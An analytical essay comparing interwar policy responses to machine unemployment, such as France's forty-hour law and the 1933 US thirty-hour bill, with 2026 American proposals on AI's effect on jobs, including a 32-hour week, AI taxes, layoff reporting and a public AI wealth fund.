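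Sauvy rejected the view, still common among union leaders, that machines caused lasting unemployment. He thought technical progress created work and that France needed more output, not less labour. René Belin, a union leader, replied that the eight-hour day of 1919 had not held industry back. Sauvy answered that France had been disarming in 1919, which released workers for other jobs, but was now rearming and needed all its workers. German workers were averaging 47 hours a week. The need to rearm was Sauvy's best argument, and it grew stronger as war came closer.

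His group's figures were less reliable. The group estimated that the law had taken at most 100,000 people off the unemployment rolls and had reduced output by 20 per cent of what France could have produced, a loss of 30 billion francs a year. Output would have risen by 20 per cent if France had gone from 40 hours back to 48 and everyone had worked the extra time at the same pace, so the estimate seems to allow little for new hiring or faster work. It is also higher than any loss Cohen-Setton and colleagues found for the law's first year.

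The campaigners also ignored inconvenient evidence. From August to December 1937, a committee of officials, employers and union representatives surveyed production in 13 sectors, with technical help from Sauvy's department. Its findings on output per hour were inconclusive, but Sauvy and his allies kept to their verdict. Sauvy complained that parliament had passed the law without even the most basic studies. The historian Michel Margairaz has since shown that Blum and the bill's sponsor, the economist André Philip, had compared the bill with shorter hours in five other countries and discussed the cost of reorganising production.

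This history also affects how far to trust later research. Cohen-Setton and colleagues warn that Sauvy had a lifelong interest in proving the law harmful, and they took the start dates from the original decrees rather than from him. But their production figures come from an index he designed in 1937. They also quote the journal *L'Activité Économique*, which blamed the law for the fall in mining output, as a contemporary source. Marjolin and Schwob were among the journal's main creators, so it is hardly an independent source.

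### The decrees of November 1938

Édouard Daladier, who became prime minister in April 1938, began to relax the limit in stages. That November he made Paul Reynaud, who had opposed the law from the start, his finance minister. Reynaud had Sauvy draft new decrees with Michel Debré, a future prime minister. Their decree of 12 November allowed a six-day week and let employers run up to 48 hours without permission, at a very low overtime premium. The unions called a general strike for 30 November, but it failed. Another decree of 12 November created an institute of economic analysis headed by Sauvy, but parliament's finance committee objected to the cost and the institute did not start work until the war.

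The average working week rose from 39.2 hours in October 1938 to 41 in May 1939, and output reached its highest level since 1931. Marjolin credited Reynaud with the recovery, but nobody at the time could tell how much of it was in arms production. Cohen-Setton and colleagues could not measure the decrees' effect because Reynaud had loosened the limit in every industry at once, leaving none for comparison, and France was at war within a year.

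## Interwar measures and current AI proposals compared

American lawmakers, unions and campaigners have proposed a modern counterpart to nearly every interwar response to machine unemployment, but only a few state rules had become law by December 2026. The matches below are rough.

| Interwar measure | What came of it | Closest counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-hour bill, 1933 | Passed the Senate, never became law | Thirty-two-hour week bill |
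| Tax on employers with small wage bills, 1940 | Congress did not pass it | Taxes on AI sales, robots and layoffs |
| Relief jobs under the WPA | Ended when the war created other jobs | Public jobs funded by an AI tax |
| Official inquiries, 1928 to 1941 | Led to a monthly unemployment survey, but no count of displaced workers | Layoff notices that name AI |
| Limits and bans on machines | Lapsed in the United States, delayed mechanisation in Germany | Calls and lawsuits to halt frontier AI |
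| Unemployment insurance and severance pay | Lasted | Higher benefits and retraining funds |
| The technocrats' equal allowance | Nobody tried it | Dividends from public shares in AI companies |

### A thirty-two-hour week

On 8 September 2026 Representative Mark Takano of California and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano had first proposed in 2021. It would amend the 1938 law that established the forty-hour week. Its backers include the main union federation and the United Auto Workers, according to Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026).

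The bill's terms are stricter than those of 1938. Its overtime threshold would fall in stages, reaching 32 hours a week four years after the bill became law (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*). Employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. They would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for 40 hours, or $25 an hour. Cutting the week to 32 hours at the same weekly pay raises the hourly rate by a quarter, to $31.25. An employer who still wants 40 hours pays time and a half for the last eight, which brings the worker's weekly pay to $1,375. Four such workers cost $5,500 a week, while five people on 32 hours cost $5,000 for the same 160 hours. Hiring the fifth person saves money only if their health insurance, training and other fixed costs come to less than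 $500 a week.

Either way, labour that once cost $4,000 costs at least a quarter more. Black's 1933 bill left that cost with workers. The French law of 1936 put it on employers within months and reduced output. The new bill spreads the increase over four years, at about 5.7 per cent a year on top of ordinary raises. If output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year, labour cost per unit would still rise by about 3.6 per cent a year.

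Supporters expect AI to close that gap. Sataua cites an estimate by the sociologist Juliet Schor that AI could let 35 million workers, 28 per cent of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. But if AI makes up for the lost hours, employers have no reason to hire more people, so the estimate supports the bill as a way to gain free time, not to create jobs. Takano and Sanders mostly argue for it in the same way, as a fair share of past and future productivity gains.

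The bill would also miss many of the people AI affects most. It covers only "nonexempt" employees, meaning those with a legal right to overtime, which many salaried professionals lack.

Sanders writes in an undated article, *It's Time for a 4-day Work Week*, that the Senate had "overwhelmingly passed legislation to establish a 30-hour work week" by 1933. At a 2024 hearing, Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, also recalled the union's campaign for a 30-hour week (Fortune, 2024). The Senate did pass the bill, but it had no protection for pay and never became law. The vote is good evidence that a much shorter week was once a mainstream idea, but it can't show how one would have worked.

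### Taxes on AI, and the jobs they would fund

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, lists four taxes on employers who automate: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. The argument for them is partly about revenue, since roughly three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour and the law taxes capital more lightly.

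In a hypothetical case, a worker earning $100,000 might generate $30,000 in payroll and income tax. If the employer replaces the worker with $60,000 of AI services, it keeps $40,000 as profit and owes at most $8,400 on it at the federal rate of 21 per cent. The leading AI companies make no profit yet, so they owe no federal corporate income tax on the $60,000. Some of that money becomes taxable wages and profits elsewhere, but the government probably still collects less tax than before.

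The most developed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the House with two colleagues on 7 August 2026. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) sets out how it would work. Large AI companies would pay a tax based on their revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens (short pieces of text that a language model processes) they sell, whichever is higher. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, whose name echoes the New Deal's WPA, to give grants for jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, adds that the jobs must be at least 30 hours a week and come with health cover and paid leave.

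The closest precedent for Casar's tax may be the musicians' royalty on records in the 1940s, which also fell on the product and paid for work. Like O'Mahoney's tax of 1940, Casar's has the weakness of ignoring what the technology does to jobs. An AI service that helps a nurse write notes is taxed at the same rate as one that replaces a clerk. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that use them pay the tax only if they do so to cut workforce costs, and officials would have to decide which uses qualify.

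Scale is a bigger difficulty. A 10 per cent tax on $100 billion of AI companies' taxable services a year would raise $10 billion, enough to employ 125,000 people at $80,000 a job, including benefits. The WPA employed more than three million people at its peak, and three million such jobs would cost $240 billion a year. Vickers and Ziebarth doubt that the United States would ever agree to a programme large enough to employ everyone displaced by automation. The country has tried public employment on that scale only in the Depression and, through conscription, in the world wars. Vickers and Ziebarth also worry that public jobs keep people in places they would do better to leave.

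### Counting the jobs that AI takes

American firms have to warn workers and the state before a mass layoff. In 2025, New York became the first state to ask about AI on these notices, when its labour department began asking whether technology was a reason for the layoffs. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI on a notice in the year after the change.

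Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027. It applies when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state must publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of its costs and possible penalties, but *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a note by the law firm Littler, says the existing 60-day notice period and penalties stay the same.

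The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. It has been in committee since November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Another Senate bill would make reporting voluntary, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts six federal bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, most of them about data or training. It also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

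Kaplan raised the same doubt in 1937, and the first results suggest it was justified. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts, attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. Employers reported none on New York's forms. Executives may like to mention AI to investors because it makes a cut look like progress, but prefer not to mention it on a legal form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

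American employers ordinarily lay off more than a million and a half people a month, so even Challenger's 142,393 is less than 1 per cent of an eleven-month total. Layoff notices also leave out vacancies that employers decide not to fill, so a firm that saved labour by the gradual "nibbling away" that Jerome described would never need to send one.

Surveys and company records may catch more. The Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI since 2023. Since early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an Economic Index that sorts users' conversations by kind of work. The index covers only one company's customers and measures use, not job losses. Still, Feigenbaum and Gross could study the telephone operators only because AT&T's records survived, and AI companies' records could be as useful to later researchers.

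### Halting frontier AI

The interwar idea of a ten-year scientific holiday never went beyond sermons and speeches. Current demands are more concrete. Sataua notes that Sanders has called for a pause in AI development. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings of danger to humanity. Jobs are a secondary reason, as they were in the Bishop of Ripon's sermon.

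A halt would be easier to enforce than most interwar limits, since it would bind a few large companies rather than hundreds of village cigar factories. It would also affect jobs sooner than a research pause in 1927 would have, because AI companies sell new models soon after training them. But employers could keep installing existing models, which most are still learning to use. Ricardo's objection also applies, because developers abroad could continue their work.

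Companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption from antitrust law, as the cotton mills did. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. The cotton code is a reason to keep any exemption narrow, because once the mills could cooperate legally they used machine limits to cut output.

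### Benefits, retraining and shares in AI companies

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits", and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund for training and small-business programmes. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks, and that it had no co-sponsors.

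A worker who drew the full benefit would get 19.5 weeks' wages, compared with 8 under a typical state law of 1937. If one worker in twenty drew it in a bad year, the cost would be nearly 2 per cent of all wages, or about $240 billion on a national wage bill of some $13 trillion. State funds would pay part of that, but $30 billion would cover little of the rest.

The bill keeps the best feature of the 1935 system, since workers could claim benefits without proving that AI had taken their jobs. It also keeps a gap in that system, because unemployment insurance offers little to graduates who have never found a job. The Horizon Fund would help some of these graduates through paid training for jobs that depend on human judgement, trust or physical presence.

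Retraining has more support in Congress than new taxes do. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner introduced in July, would create a national board to support training for workers as AI spreads. As with the British trade courses of the 1930s, the success of this training would also depend on employers hiring.

Sanders wants to give the public a share of the companies themselves. According to a summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would transfer half their stock to a public fund. By the summary's estimate, the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and it would pay out 5 per cent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per person.

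Like the technocrats' energy certificates, this income would not depend on having a job. It would be far too small to replace a wage, but it would grow if AI companies became much more valuable, which is when people might need it most. The leading AI developers make no profit, so at first the fund might have to sell shares to pay the dividend. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with stakes in AI, though neither has proposed a 50 per cent tax. In September Roll Call found that Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors either.

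### How historians use these cases

Vickers and Ziebarth, who surveyed two centuries of technological change, think it would be "foolish" to list proposals because the right policy depends on a country's circumstances and institutions, and because nobody can predict which policies a new technology will require. They recommend flexibility and cautious experiments, such as trials of a universal basic income. They also see little sense in building a welfare system for a transition that has not happened yet.

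That last view fits poorly with their own example of disability insurance, which already existed when factory jobs disappeared. A government could raise unemployment benefits now, whether or not AI displaces many people.

In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue that people who write about automation use history badly. Many popular books include a short chapter in which machines destroy some jobs, create more, and leave everyone better off. Schneider and Vipond think this leaves out lasting harm. In the British boot trade, for instance, mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, but the old bootmakers did not get the new jobs. Hand spinning once employed up to a fifth of British women and children, and the losses from its collapse lasted at least into the 1830s.

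They also warn against picking a precedent of the wrong size, and suggest that only the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may match what technologists expect of AI. If so, the interwar cases are too small to be a guide to total job loss. They may still help with narrower problems, such as who pays for a shorter working week.

Historical cases can mislead pessimists too. A campaigner who cites the 1933 Senate vote but leaves out what happened to the bill is also using history selectively. Schneider and Vipond recommend knowing enough about a case to see how its setting differed from the present.

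### Speed and range

Electric motors took about thirty years to spread through American factories. Vickers and Ziebarth attribute the delay to the other investments a new technology needs, such as power lines and rebuilt factory floors. AI has reached individuals much faster. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 4 per cent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9 per cent in mid-2025, and the share has probably grown a good deal since. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a company has to check the results, protect its data and reorganise the work. Sometimes the reorganisation is simple, as when cinemas installed sound equipment and dismissed their musicians. Customer service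 by text may also be easier to reorganise than a factory.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They also see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, governments have years to adjust, as they did with motors.

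AI can do many more tasks than most interwar machines could. A dial exchange only connected calls. Anthropic's first Economic Index, in February 2025, found that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 per cent of occupations. Using Claude for a task does not mean it has replaced workers, and the models have improved greatly since then. Schneider and Vipond compare AI with early industrial machinery, which replaced muscle and dexterity in many trades, because developers now hope AI will do the same for thinking. The motor was similarly general, but it still needed a different machine for each job.

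### Demand and the missing white-collar jobs

Demand looks much healthier in 2026 than it was in 1933. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and lists AI as a possible cause. Axios (2026) summarised the report in *1m+ missing jobs*.

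The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumed growth rate. If there were 70 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020, growth of 1.5 per cent a year would give 77.7 million after seven years, and growth of 1.2 per cent would give 76.1 million. A 0.3-point difference in the assumed rate therefore accounts for the whole gap.

The timing also suggests other causes. The decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates had just risen sharply and technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring. RAISE US is not neutral either, since its chief executive, Gina Raimondo, praises Senator Mark Kelly's bill in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements. AI may still have contributed to the decline.

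Two studies from 2025 looked at individual workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024.

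The two studies can both be right, because the Danish one mostly follows people who already had jobs. Together with the Burning Glass report, they fit a pattern in which employers keep their staff and hire fewer beginners. That is roughly the reverse of what happened at the telephone exchanges, where older operators did worst and young women entering work found other jobs.

Even if AI explained all of the 1.5 million, that would be about 0.9 per cent of the labour force. Hawley has cited forecasts of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment within five years, and no current figure is close to that. The interwar evidence does suggest that a recession would make matters worse, as one did for the telephone operators.

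### Ownership

Compensation for lost jobs through lower prices can fail when one firm controls a new technology, as AT&T did with the dial telephone. According to the summary of Sanders's wealth fund bill, the eight richest Americans, whom it calls "AI oligarchs", hold over $2.9 trillion, more than the bottom 59 per cent of households. Ramzanali writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

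But concentrated wealth does not mean that AI companies can keep the gains from automation. They compete with each other and with models that anyone can download, and the leading developers still lose money. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the saving goes to the companies that use it. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with AI may cut its premiums or pay its shareholders more, depending on how much competition it faces. Policyholders who pay less have more money to spend on other things. So competition among insurers, banks and software firms may matter as much for jobs as competition among AI developers.

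Dahlberg warned in 1933 that trouble comes when the owners of new machines stop investing their gains, and this warning also applies to AI. A fall in AI investment could cause a slump in which displaced workers cannot find other jobs, even if AI had displaced few people by then.

### Where displaced workers could go

Vickers and Ziebarth conclude, from what they admit is a small number of cases, that a successful transition needs a booming sector to absorb displaced workers. Manufacturing did this in the two industrial revolutions but not in the Depression. They attribute the successes largely to luck, since no government had planned the booms.

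According to the Burning Glass figures, the rest of the American economy has been growing fast enough to absorb far more people than white-collar work has lost. But many of the jobs elsewhere may pay less or need different training, and Schneider and Vipond cite research finding that much of the new work of recent decades is poorly paid and insecure. They also doubt the usual answer, retraining, because nobody can predict well which skills employers will want after a major change in technology.

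The harder problem is whether AI could also do the new jobs. In a model by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, described by Vickers and Ziebarth, people invent new tasks that workers at first do more cheaply than machines, but machines later take them over. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, employment does not fall. If labour is expensive enough compared with machines, machines end up doing everything. A telephone operator replaced by a dial exchange could become a typist because the exchange could not type, and no interwar machine threatened every office job at once.

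Some people who follow AI closely expect that protection to end soon. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If so, retraining in law or programming would not protect a displaced accountant. Physical work, and work that customers want a person to do, would last longer, and the Kelly bill's training grants target those jobs. But if millions of former office workers competed for them, wages in those jobs would probably fall.

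Kapoor and his co-authors would reply that performing like an expert on tests is not the same as doing an expert's whole job, and that clients, courts and employers will take time to rely on AI. That delay would protect people who already have jobs better than those looking for a first one, since a firm can stop hiring trainees long before it trusts AI to replace a senior partner.

Vickers and Ziebarth expected no mass unemployment for at least several decades. They made an exception for AI that truly matched human abilities, for which they thought history offered little guidance. In 2019 they believed such AI was far off, citing a survey in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every human job within 120 years.
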